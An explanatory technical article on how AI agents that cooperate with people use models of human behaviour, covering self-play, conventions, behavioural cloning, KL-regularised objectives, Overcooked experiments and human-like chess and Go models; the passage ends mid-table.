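# Modelling typical human behaviour for AI agents that must cooperate with people

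## Why cooperating with people requires a model of how they behave

Research on human-AI coordination studies agents that share a task with people, such as a car at a busy junction, a teammate in a video game, or an assistant working through a problem with its user. Such an agent has to predict what the people around it will do and act in ways they can follow. Most of the research uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward, or search, in which it looks ahead through the consequences of possible moves. Both methods produce a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A person's habits at the same task also amount to a policy, but an unwritten one, and much of the research consists of estimating it from records of what people did.

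The most famous game-playing programs did not use any such estimate. They learned by self-play, in which a program plays a very large number of games against copies of itself and shifts its policy toward whatever won. That was enough for superhuman play in chess and Go. The same method often does badly when the human is a partner rather than an opponent, because cooperative games are structured differently from competitive ones.

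### Opponents and partners

A two-player game is zero-sum when one player's gain is always the other's loss. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) compare such a game with a cooperative one, using a small tree of moves. The agent goes left or right, then the human goes left or right, and the game ends with one of four scores.

| | Human then goes left | Human then goes right |
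|---|---|---|
| Agent goes left | 1 | 8 |
| Agent goes right | 3 | 7 |

Suppose first that the number is the agent's winnings and the human's loss. A competent human goes left after either move, which leaves the agent with 1 if it went left and 3 if it went right. The agent therefore goes right and expects 3. If the human then goes right by mistake, the agent gets 7, since an opponent's mistake can only raise the agent's score.

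Now suppose both players receive the number. The agent assumes its partner is competent, so it goes left, expecting the partner to go right and both to get 8. But if the partner goes left, both get 1, the worst result in the tree.

A little arithmetic shows what the agent lacked. Say the partner goes left by mistake with probability p, whichever way the agent has gone. Going left is then worth 8 − 7p on average and going right is worth 7 − 4p, so going right becomes the better choice once p exceeds one third. Nothing in the rules of the game gives p. The agent can get it only from evidence about how this partner, or people like this partner, behave. (Knowing the error rate has some use in the competitive version too: against an opponent who blunders more than two times in three, going left pays better. But there the agent can ignore the matter and still be sure of its 3.)

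An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain the long-established result that sound self-play algorithms for two-player zero-sum games converge to a minimax equilibrium. In a balanced game, a player who follows its part of any such equilibrium will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, so it doesn't matter which one training finds. With enough computing power and memory, self-play can in principle solve any finite game of this kind. This guarantee does not hold for games that involve cooperation, and Bakhtin and colleagues add that even infinite computing power would not restore it.

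Teams of humans and self-trained agents had done well at the video games Dota and Capture the Flag before 2019, which seems to suggest that agents can cooperate with people without a model of how they behave. Carroll and colleagues answer that the agents' individual skill may account for those wins. An agent that aims and moves better than any human can win a game for its team without coordinating much with its teammates.

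### Many workable conventions

Cooperation can fail even when neither player makes a mistake, because a cooperative task often has more than one good solution and the players may have settled on different ones.

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis of this situation in 1969. In his account, as presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), a convention is an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. Everyone conforms and expects the others to conform, but would have been as willing to follow some alternative if the others had followed it. In the encyclopedia's example, two friends want to have dinner together at either Luigi's or Fabio's and don't care which. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. For an agent, then, a convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds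 only if the partners share it.

Two copies of a self-play agent playing the dinner game will soon settle on, say, Luigi's, and score 1 every time from then on. If the people of the town go to Fabio's, the agent will score 0 with every one of them. More training won't help, since the training score is already perfect and doesn't reflect this failure. Matching people is harder when a task has more such choices. Ten independent two-way choices give 1,024 workable combinations, and an agent that arrives at one of them by luck has one chance in 1,024 of matching a given group on all ten.

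Language is the clearest real example. Bakhtin and colleagues note that an agent trained from scratch in a cooperative game where players can communicate freely would almost certainly not end up using English. In Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards and give each other hints about them, self-trained agents learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card is playable. This code works well, but no human would understand it immediately.

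In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) saw conventions of this kind form when they trained ten agents to reach goals on a grid, each seeing only its own surroundings. In some training runs the agents learned to keep to one side of the road, and in others they learned to keep to the other. Agents scored well with their training partners but worse with agents from a run that had settled on the opposite side. The researchers then added to self-play a small number of observations of the group that the agent was about to join. This was enough for the agent to learn the group's convention, although copying those few observations without self-play did not produce an agent that drove well.

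The method assumes that the group already plays some equilibrium. If it does, a few observations are very informative, because they only have to pick out one equilibrium from a short list. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption because real people are often suboptimal, so their agent needs a fuller model of people that includes their mistakes. Critics of Lewis make a related point about conventions. Margaret Gilbert objected that he required near-complete conformity, when a circle of friends may well have a convention of sending thank-you notes that few of them still follow. An agent joining such a circle needs to know both that the convention exists and how often people follow it.

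Some researchers have tried to avoid human data, for instance by training an agent with a varied population of artificial partners or by preventing it from making arbitrary choices between equivalent actions. In 2022 Bakhtin and colleagues judged that such methods had achieved some success in simplified settings but had not matched humans in large collaborative ones. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), a paper on cooperation between partners who have never practised together, still lists building agents that reliably follow human-compatible conventions as an open problem.

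### Learning a human model from records

A human model is any model that predicts what a person will do. Researchers sometimes write one by hand, but the usual way to get one is behavioural cloning, which means training a model by supervised learning to reproduce the actions people took in recorded data. The data are pairs of a situation s and the action a that a person took in it. The model outputs a probability for each available action, and training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which over N recorded pairs is

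loss = −(1/N) Σ log τ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where τ(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to action a in situation s. If the model gave 0.70 to what the person did, that pair contributes 0.36 to the sum. If it gave 0.01, the pair contributes 4.6. Suppose the records contain a hundred visits to the same situation, in which people took the first of three actions 70 times, the second 29 times and the third once. The probabilities with the lowest loss are then exactly the observed frequencies, 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01.

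Researchers use such a clone in two ways. It can play the partner while the agent trains, so that the agent learns a best response, the policy that scores highest given how the other players behave. In the tree above, the best response to a partner who errs half the time is to go right, which averages 5 against 4.5. A clone can also serve as a human proxy, replacing real people when researchers test a finished agent. Tests with people are expensive, and *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) reports that the field increasingly relies on clones instead, a practice it traces to the work of Carroll and colleagues on the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. The less accurately a proxy imitates people, the less informative a good score with it is.

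In chess, Go and the strategy game Diplomacy, clones play worse than the people whose games they learned from. They are also unreliable in situations that the records do not cover, which causes problems when an agent is trained to be a best response to a clone. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how this happens. The agent tries something no human would do, and the clone replies more or less arbitrarily. If the reply happens to raise the score, the agent learns to provoke it. A real partner faced with the same behaviour may be confused, or may conclude that the agent makes no sense and quit.

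Simply copying people produces a weak agent, but an agent optimised freely against a model that imitates them can behave strangely. Most work on human-compatible agents looks for a compromise between imitation and unrestricted optimisation.

### Reward minus a penalty for leaving human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, state the compromise as a single objective, which they used to choose moves in Diplomacy. The agent picks its policy π to maximise

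expected reward − λ · KL(π‖τ)

Here τ is the anchor policy, a fixed human-like policy that usually comes from behavioural cloning. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/τ(a))

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The regularisation strength, λ, is the weight on staying close to the anchor relative to earning reward. Hu and colleagues applied the idea to Hanabi, and developers use an objective of the same form when they train language models on human feedback.

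For a single decision the best policy has a closed form. Let Q(a) be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now. Then

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

where ∝ means that the right-hand sides still have to be divided by their sum, Z, to make the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes a line or two. Write π* for the policy in the formula. Substituting it into the definition of KL divergence shows that the objective equals λ·log Z − λ·KL(π‖π*), for any π at all. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its highest, zero, when π equals π*.

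In this example, the anchor τ = (0.70, 0.29, 0.01) comes from the hundred recorded visits, and the three actions have values Q = (1, 0, 3).

| | First action | Second action | Third action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 0.73 |
| λ = 10 | 0.718 | 0.269 | 0.013 | 0.76 |
| λ = 1 | 0.795 | 0.121 | 0.084 | 1.05 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.545 | 0.031 | 0.425 | 1.82 |

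At λ = 10 the agent is hard to tell from the people in the records. At λ = 1 it behaves somewhat better than they do, taking the popular, decent first action more often and the worthless second action less than half as often. At λ = 0.5 it takes the third action, which people took once in a hundred visits, more than two times in five, and below about λ = 0.47 that action becomes its most likely choice. The change is abrupt because the formula depends exponentially on 1/λ. The third action starts at odds of 1 to 70 against the first and is worth 2 more, so the formula multiplies those odds by exp(2/λ), which is about 7 at λ = 1 and about 55 at λ = 0.5.

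λ has the same units as the reward, so its size can only be interpreted relative to the reward's scale. Hu and colleagues used values from 1 to 10 in Hanabi, where a perfect game scores 25, while Jacob and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.001 in Diplomacy, where a player's score is a fraction of one.

The human model also enters the formula twice, directly as τ and indirectly through Q. It affects Q because an action's value depends on how everyone will respond to it, and the agent has to make assumptions about those responses. A Q of 3 for the third action may mean that most people have overlooked a good move, or that the agent has misjudged how a partner will react to a move partners rarely see. The formula raises the action's probability equally in both cases, and only the anchor limits the increase.

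### The two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence penalises different things depending on the order of its arguments. KL(π‖τ) weights each action by how often the agent takes it, and the penalty is infinite if the agent gives any probability to an action that the anchor rules out. KL(τ‖π) weights each action by how often humans take it, and the penalty is infinite if the agent never does something that humans sometimes do. In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) encountered the first kind of infinite penalty when they trained language models toward a target that gave some outputs zero probability, and they had to replace the zeros with small positive numbers.

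Drivers might pass a parked van on the left or on the right but never mount the pavement. If the penalty is KL(π‖τ), the agent can always pass on the left and incur only a modest penalty, but no reward can justify mounting the pavement. Using KL(τ‖π) instead makes the agent keep passing on both sides, but does not directly penalise it for mounting the pavement.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), a paper on training language models, derives the best policy under KL(τ‖π), which is π(a) = λ·τ(a)/(c − Q(a)), with the constant c chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. With the same anchor, the same rewards and λ = 1, this gives about (0.35, 0.10, 0.56). The third action's probability is well above the 0.084 in the table. Even if the third action never appeared in the records, so that τ = (0.70, 0.30, 0), the agent would take it 55% of the time, whereas under KL(π‖τ) it would never take it.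 However, KL(τ‖π) keeps some probability on the second action, which people like but which earns nothing. At λ = 0.1 the agent still takes it about 1% of the time, compared with about three times in a trillion under KL(π‖τ).

Behavioural cloning minimises a divergence of the KL(τ‖π) kind, because lowering the cross-entropy loss is the same as lowering the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model, with the human distribution written first. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts this with reward-driven training, which uses the opposite order. *EMA Policy Gradient* shows by the same algebra that a KL(τ‖π) penalty amounts to adding a cloning term to the reward. Lerer and Peysakhovich had already added such a term in their traffic game, using raw observations instead of an anchor policy. Training for many agents therefore uses both orders. The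 human-first order is used to fit the anchor, which spreads probability over everything people do, including their errors, and the opposite order is used while the agent learns to improve on the anchor.

In practice the choice may matter less than these figures suggest. Jacob and colleagues used KL(π‖τ) in Diplomacy, while their tree search for chess and Go implicitly used KL(τ‖π), and they did not find the exact form critical. This is plausible when λ is large enough to keep the agent close to typical human behaviour. At λ = 10, the two formulas agree to within a thousandth on every action in the example. They diverge when λ is small and an action that people rarely take has a large expected reward.

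The penalty also strictly prohibits actions less often than the mathematics implies, because a clone built as a neural network normally gives every action some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof that when the anchor gives every action some probability, the best policy under KL(π‖τ) does too. The penalty then only discourages actions, and a large enough Q can outweigh it.

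The records contain little information about such rare actions. A behavioural clone's loss depends mostly on what people do often, so an action that appears once in a hundred examples barely affects it. But a rare action, whether by a person or by the agent, can have large consequences. Does an agent that must cooperate with people gain more from predicting their typical behaviour well, or from predicting their rare actions?

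## Overcooked: training an agent with a model of its human partner

*Overcooked* is a video game in which players run a kitchen together. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version in 2019 to find out whether the problem in their small tree of moves, where an agent expects a perfect partner and gets an ordinary one, also appears in a game that people play. The game has since become the standard test in the field. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count more than 700 papers that use it to study zero-shot coordination, or cooperating with a partner the agent never met in training.

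Two cooks share a kitchen laid out on a grid. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while it cooks, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points. A game lasts 400 steps, or one minute for a human player. On every step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of it. The cooking is easy, but teams lose time because the cooks block each other or both go for a dish when a pot still needs an onion.

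There are five kitchens. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages each cook has a separate room. The onions are next to the pots and the serving counter is far away in one room, and the other room has the reverse, so each cook is better placed for a different job. Coordination Ring is a loop where the cooks get in each other's way unless both walk in the same direction. In Forced Coordination one cook can reach only the onions and dishes and the other only the pots and the serving counter, so neither can make a soup alone. Counter Circuit is a longer loop around a central counter, and the best teams pass onions across the counter instead of carrying them around it.

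### Two clones for each kitchen

Carroll and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and recorded them playing in pairs. They threw out incomplete games and games in which the pair scored less than one person could have alone. That left about 16 games for most kitchens and 12 for Forced Coordination, each roughly 1,200 steps long.

The researchers split each kitchen's games at random into two halves and trained a behavioural clone on each half. The agent trained with one clone and was tested with the other, which stood in for a human. If the same clone had filled both roles, the agent might have scored well only by learning that clone's quirks.

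The clones had to be simple because there was so little data. Each was a network with two layers of 64 units that took 64 hand-picked features as input, such as the relative positions of the nearest onion and the other cook, rather than the full state of the kitchen. The researchers trained five candidates on each half of the data and chose by hand a pair in which the proxy scored slightly higher than the training clone, because real people usually play better than their clones.

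The clones sometimes got stuck, for instance when two of them kept walking into each other. These clones have no memory, so their action probabilities stay the same until the situation changes. The researchers added a rule that made a clone take a random action once it had spent three steps in the same position. As far as they could tell, this changed nothing else about how the clones played.

### From self-play to the clone

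The next step was to embed the training clone in the environment. Suppose T(s′ | s, a, b) is the probability that situation s leads to situation s′ when the agent takes action a and its partner takes action b, and h(b | s) is the clone's probability of taking b. From the agent's side, the kitchen then follows the rule

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ h(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

where the sum runs over the partner's possible actions b. The partner has become part of the kitchen's physics, like an obstacle that moves about and carries onions. What remains is an ordinary one-player problem, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can work on it. Carroll and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far the policy can shift in one update. The result is an approximate best response to the clone. Unlike the agents with an anchor policy, this one pays no penalty for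 playing differently from people. Human data affects it only through the partner it trains with.

Training with the clone from the start usually failed. Both cooks earn the points for every soup, so an untrained agent paired with a competent clone tended to let the clone do the cooking. The researchers therefore began with pure self-play and gradually reduced its share to zero, leaving the clone as the only partner. In Cramped Room, the shift began after 500,000 steps and ended after 3 million. Forced Coordination didn't need this shift, since an agent that leaves the work to its partner there earns nothing. In every kitchen, the agent also received small extra rewards for useful steps such as putting an onion in a pot, and these also shrank to zero during training.

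### Scores with the proxy and with people

Carroll and colleagues compared the human-aware agent with three others. The first trained in ordinary self-play. The second came from population-based training. Three agents trained with one another, and an altered copy of the best periodically replaced the worst. The third was the clone itself, playing the agent's part by pure imitation. As an upper benchmark, they also trained an agent directly with the proxy, which gave it a perfect model of its test partner.

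The two self-trained agents scored very well when paired with copies of themselves, but their scores fell so far with the proxy that they struggled to match the clone. The human-aware agent outscored both self-trained agents and came closer to the benchmark. It still fell short because the clone it trained with behaves somewhat differently from the proxy.

In the test with real people, 60 participants each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The human-aware agent did better overall, but its advantage was smaller than with the proxy and varied by kitchen.

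| Kitchen | How well two copies of the clone played | Human-aware agent with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Like average people | Beat the self-trained agents, and pairs of people |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Like average people | Same from one starting room; from the other, it had learned to leave most of the hard work to its partner |
| Coordination Ring | Like average people | Beat the self-trained agents, and pairs of people |
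| Forced Coordination | Clearly worse than people | About level with the better self-trained agent |
| Counter Circuit | Clearly worse than people | About level with the better self-trained agent |

The agent gained least where the clone was a poor copy of people. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the gain was also smaller because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-trained agents kept trying to take one route out with a finished soup, even when someone was standing in the way. Unlike the proxy, a person soon learns to keep clear of that route. The human-aware agent requires less of this adjustment, so it also benefits less from it.

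The result is statistically a little fragile. The analysis excluded 41 games in which people did nothing or seemed to be testing the agent's limits, for instance by getting in its way. The human-aware agent's lead over the self-play agent was significant without those games (p = 0.01) but not quite significant when they were included (p = 0.06). Excluding these games is reasonable in a test of cooperation, but a deployed agent would also meet people who behave this way.

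In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot and stood waiting for a soup from it while its partner filled the bottom one. The human-aware agent used both pots. In Coordination Ring, the self-trained agents acted as if everyone would go the same way round for a given part of the job, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The human-aware agent tended to follow the person's choice of route when it carried onions, but it took the shorter route to collect a soup regardless of which way the person went.

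### A planner with the wrong model

A wrong human model can also hurt an agent's performance. Carroll and colleagues built planners, which rely on search instead of a learned policy, for the two kitchens where the search was fast enough. One planner worked out the best joint plan for both cooks, made its first move, and then planned again based on what its partner did. It did badly with the proxy, largely because its plans assumed a partner who moved as fast as possible, and people are much slower. A planner given an exact model of the proxy did better.

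The researchers then gave a planner the training clone as its human model and paired it with the proxy, but the planner scored little or nothing. They had made both clones deterministic to keep the search manageable, so each always took its most likely action. When the planner's prediction failed, the two cooks could get stuck in a loop, with no randomness to break it. The clone and the proxy had learned from the same pool of players in the same kitchens, so the error in the human model was fairly small, yet it was enough to undo the model's benefit. The agent trained with PPO coped better with the same mismatch, probably because its partner had acted with some randomness throughout training.

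That suggests the clone may have helped only because its erratic behaviour exposed the agent to more situations, not because it resembled people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, since population-based training should also make an agent robust and had failed. But that training used a population of only three agents, which offers little variety.

### Varied partners instead of human data

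Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested training with varied partners on a larger scale. Their method, fictitious co-play, first trains 32 agents separately in self-play. Because these agents never meet, they can settle on different conventions. The researchers keep three versions of each agent: the untrained one, the one that earned half the final reward, and the fully trained one. They then train a new agent as the best response to all 96. These partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

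The agent did much better when its training included the unfinished versions. With a human proxy, it delivered 10.6 soups a game, compared with 4.7 when it had trained only with finished partners. With an untrained partner, it delivered 8.6 and 1.0 respectively. Adding more partners mattered less. An agent trained with the three versions of just four partners still delivered 8.4 soups with the proxy, far more than one trained with 32 finished experts. In this game, experience with clumsy partners helped more than experience with many different conventions.

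In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with various agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a behavioural clone using Carroll and colleagues' method. The clone-trained agent again outperformed the agent trained by plain self-play. People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to the clone-trained one, though this result was only just significant (p = 0.047).

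The comparison by Strouse and colleagues does not show that human data is unnecessary. They recorded five games per kitchen and used half of that data for the training clone, so it learned from about two and a half games, while the 2019 clones had learned from six to eight. They saw no noticeable drop in performance from using less data, but their clones did play worse than the earlier ones in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. The comparison was also between 96 artificial partners and a single human-like one. It showed that a varied group of partners trains a better agent than one rough clone does, but it did not test a varied group of human-like partners.

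Self-play also produces only policies that the game rewards, or that an agent passes through while learning them. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. Tomato soup takes many extra moves there, so the self-play partners all cook onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may cook with tomatoes anyway, and the fictitious co-play agent then spoils the soup. The paper therefore adds partners with their own preferences to the training pool. This still requires no human data, but the designers have to think of the preferences in advance.

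Other researchers made the artificial partners differ on purpose. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, a method for finding partners that each play well with copies of themselves but badly with one another, a sign that they follow different conventions. In its user study, people scored slightly higher with the CoMeDi agent than people did on average with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

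### Varied kitchens

In 2019 Carroll and colleagues also proposed training a single agent to work in arbitrary kitchens, because an agent trained by self-play might then have to learn more general ways of coordinating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their agent played only with itself, but in kitchens from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ different ones. Getting out of a partner's way is useful in all of them, unlike a habit such as "I take the top pot", which is useless when the positions of the pots keep changing.

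Jha and colleagues tested the cross-environment agent with 80 people, 40 in Coordination Ring and 40 in Counter Circuit, in games of 200 steps. Both kitchens were new to the agent, while the agents it was compared with had trained in them. It still scored significantly higher than fictitious co-play, but lower than E3T, a self-play method that makes the training partner act partly at random and learns to predict what the partner will do. People nevertheless rated the cross-environment agent as better at coordinating, less frustrating and more enjoyable than E3T, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suspect that giving way to people lowers the score when they play badly. In 100 newly generated kitchens, both fictitious co-play and E3T scored zero.

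Varying the surroundings doesn't remove arbitrary conventions altogether. Zhang and colleagues used a simple foraging task in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. With new partners and new goal positions, the cross-environment agent earned about half as much as one that had also trained with varied partners. Their method therefore varies both the partners and the kitchens. It trains several self-play agents across generated kitchens, keeps early, middle and late versions of them, and trains a new agent with all these versions as partners across many kitchens. The new agent also has to predict the next state of the kitchen, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner.

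This is the newest of the human studies, from November 2026. Each of 73 people played with six agents, for 200 steps each, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The combined method scored significantly higher than the other five, including fictitious co-play, CoMeDi and the cross-environment agent, and people found it more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never seen human play, but had in effect learned a rough human model from artificial partners. It predicted people's movements better than chance, and its internal estimate of a partner's skill loosely followed how much *Overcooked* experience people said they had. It also used such estimates to choose its actions. In one situation, it put its onion in the pot that needed only one more when its artificial partner was a novice, but when the partner was an expert, it used the nearer pot, which still needed two, and left the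 last onion to its partner.

Other recent studies test agents with people under different conditions. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played one-minute games in the original five kitchens. An agent trained with varied suboptimal partners coordinated well with them, but scores were generally lower than those of all-artificial teams because the people were inexperienced. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses four-minute games, partly to give agents time to adapt within a game. In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), the 30 participants worked with an agent either alone or in pairs, so some agents had to coordinate with two people at once.

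### Better human models, and whether human data still helps

A clone normally starts from random weights and has to learn both how to cook and how people cook from a handful of games. To get more out of human data, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, start instead from the weights of a self-play agent that already cooks well, and use the human games to make it more like a person. They worked with simulated people, across a large family of kitchens and without hand-picked features. An ordinary clone trained on this data never delivered a soup in the test kitchens. The clones that started from self-play did, and an agent trained with them usually made the best partner. Here too, an agent trained with a bad human model, the ordinary clone, did worse than one trained by self-play with no human model.

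The useless clone and the useful ones had almost the same cross-entropy loss. People wait on about 55% of steps because the game runs faster than they can react, and the ordinary clone got its low loss largely by predicting "wait" even more often than that. The few actions that produce a soup had little effect on its average loss, so the loss is a poor guide to whether a clone can stand in for a person.

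An ordinary clone also combines different people's behaviour into a single policy. If half of them walk clockwise and half anticlockwise, the clone may choose a direction again at every step, which no real player does. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) avoids this by assigning probabilities to whole policies, with higher-scoring policies exponentially more likely, and updating those probabilities based on how a particular person plays. It matched imitation-based models at predicting people and supporting cooperation with them, while using far less data.

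In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) model individual playing styles from recorded games. One network compresses a player's behaviour in a game into 16 numbers, and another uses those numbers to predict the player's next action. Choosing new numbers produces a new partner, often a blend of recorded players, and the agent trains with a different one each game. The recordings can come from people, artificial partners, or both. To combine them, the researchers train the model on artificial play, adjust it with a little human data, then sample styles close to the human average.

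They tested nine agents with 80 people in Counter Circuit and in a new kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter, where the cooks can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. In the table, "direct" means the agent trained with the artificial partners or a human clone, and "generated" means it trained with partners sampled from a model of those partners. The maximum-entropy population is another set of artificial partners, trained with a bonus for behaving differently from one another. The standard errors are about 1 to 3 points.

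| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, generated | Multi-strategy, direct | Multi-strategy, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play population | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi population | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human games | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| Maximum-entropy population plus human games | – | 91 | – | 93 |

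The agent trained with a simple human clone beat fictitious co-play in both kitchens, which reverses the 2021 finding. Liang and colleagues used a smaller population, 8 agents with three versions each. But in the 2021 tests with a proxy, cutting the population from 32 to 8 lowered the score by only 1.5 soups a game, so size alone probably doesn't explain the reversal. The clone-trained agent clearly lost to the one trained with the maximum-entropy population in Counter Circuit, where clones had been poor from the start, but clearly beat it in the kitchen where people had a choice of recipes. CoMeDi's agent came last in that kitchen, and its partners had never learned to use tomatoes.

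Human data still helps, then, though how much depends on what it is added to. The cleanest comparison is between the generated partners of the maximum-entropy population with and without human games. Adding the games raised the score from 81 to 91 in Counter Circuit, a difference of nearly three standard errors, and from 88 to 93 in the other kitchen, which could easily be chance. The combined agent's lead over the plain human clone in that second kitchen was not significant either (93 against 85, p = 0.43). Neither Jha and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested an agent trained on human data, so it is not known whether a few dozen recorded games would improve their agents too.

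## Chess and Go: predicting the moves of players at a given strength

Human data is scarce in *Overcooked* but not in chess. By 2020, people had played more than a billion games on Lichess, a free chess website that stores every move, the time left on each clock and both players' ratings. A rating is a number that goes up with wins and down with losses. The average on Lichess is about 1,500, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins roughly 75% of the time. With this much data, researchers can measure how well a model can predict people's moves and how that depends on the players' skill. Most of this work treats the person as an opponent, but some of it has produced engines that play on the same side as a weaker partner.

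### One network for each rating band

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested whether weakening a strong chess program makes it play like a weaker human, by limiting how many moves ahead the leading engine, Stockfish, could look. The limited versions chose the same move as the human player 33% to 41% of the time. All of them matched strong players better than weak ones, and the strongest version was the best predictor of even a fairly weak player. Leela, an open-source program that learned by self-play, matched the human move at most 46% of the time, and none of its versions fitted one skill level much better than another.

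Maia uses the same kind of neural network as Leela but learns from human games. It consists of nine networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, each trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in its band. The input is the current position and the last six moves by each side, and the output is a probability for every legal move. The training data excludes the fastest games and any moves made after a player's clock dropped below 30 seconds, since people in a hurry may move almost at random.

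Each network predicted best at or near its own rating band, with a peak accuracy between 51% and 53%. Accuracy fell on both sides, and the 1900 network was only 46% accurate on players rated 1100. No model can get close to 100% because, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out, the same player won't always make the same move in the same position.

### Stronger than weak players, weaker than strong ones

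A clone can play better than the people it copies. Suppose that 55 of 100 weak players find the right move in a position and the other 45 make various mistakes. The clone gives the right move a probability of 0.55, so if it always plays its most likely move, it gets this position right every time. Jacob and colleagues give this averaging of individual errors as the reason the weakest Maia networks seem to play better than their models. This averaging doesn't remove mistakes that most players share, and it doesn't help a clone that picks moves at random according to its probabilities.

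Strong players are harder to copy because they calculate several moves ahead. A clone doesn't do this, so it has to predict the result of their calculation from the current position alone. Playing strength rises much less from one Maia network to the next than the strength of the players in the training data, and the 1900 network plays hundreds of rating points below its band. The exception is bullet chess, where people can't calculate much either because each player has about a minute for the whole game. Clones trained on top Go players' games have the same weakness and haven't passed the middle of the expert range on Go servers.

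### Tree search with a human prior

Search can supply the missing calculation. Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind Leela, explores one line of play at a time. At each position s along the line, it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c_puct · τ(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average result so far of lines that begin with a, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried a, and N(s) is the total for all moves. The prior τ(a | s) is the probability of the move before any search, which here comes from the human model. When a line reaches a new position, the network estimates who will win from there, and the search updates the averages for every move along the line. The search tries moves with a high prior early, but each further try shrinks the second term, so a move needs good results for the search to keep trying it. When the search ends,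 the agent can choose each move with probability N(s, a)/N(s).

The constant c_puct sets the weight of the human prior relative to the results of the search. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that the shares of visits approximate the solution to a regularised objective. The reason is fairly simple. The search always picks the move with the highest score, and the visit then lowers that score, so after many visits the scores are roughly level. Call the common level C and the share of visits π(a). Ignoring the 1 in the denominator, the formula rearranges to

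π(a) = λ · τ(a) / (C − Q(a)), with λ = c_puct / √N

This is the best policy under a KL(τ‖π) penalty. Tree search with a human prior therefore already keeps the agent close to an anchor policy, and raising c_puct keeps it closer. A longer search weakens this effect, since searching four times as many lines halves the penalty weight λ.

Suppose the human model gives the natural move a probability of 0.8 and an alternative 0.2. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the search values the natural move at 0, an even game, and the alternative at 0.3. If the search explores 50 lines and these values stay fixed, the alternative gets about 24% of the visits when c_puct is 10, 46% when it is 2 and 82% when it is 0.5. The agent prefers the alternative only when c_puct is 0.5.

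### When accuracy and strength rise together

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that search made Maia 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. Jacob and colleagues reversed this result in 2022 by tuning c_puct. They used Maia for chess and, for Go, a model trained to imitate the moves in about 73,000 professional games. The table gives prediction accuracy in per cent, with 50 lines of search per move.

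| Players | Clone alone | c_puct = 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
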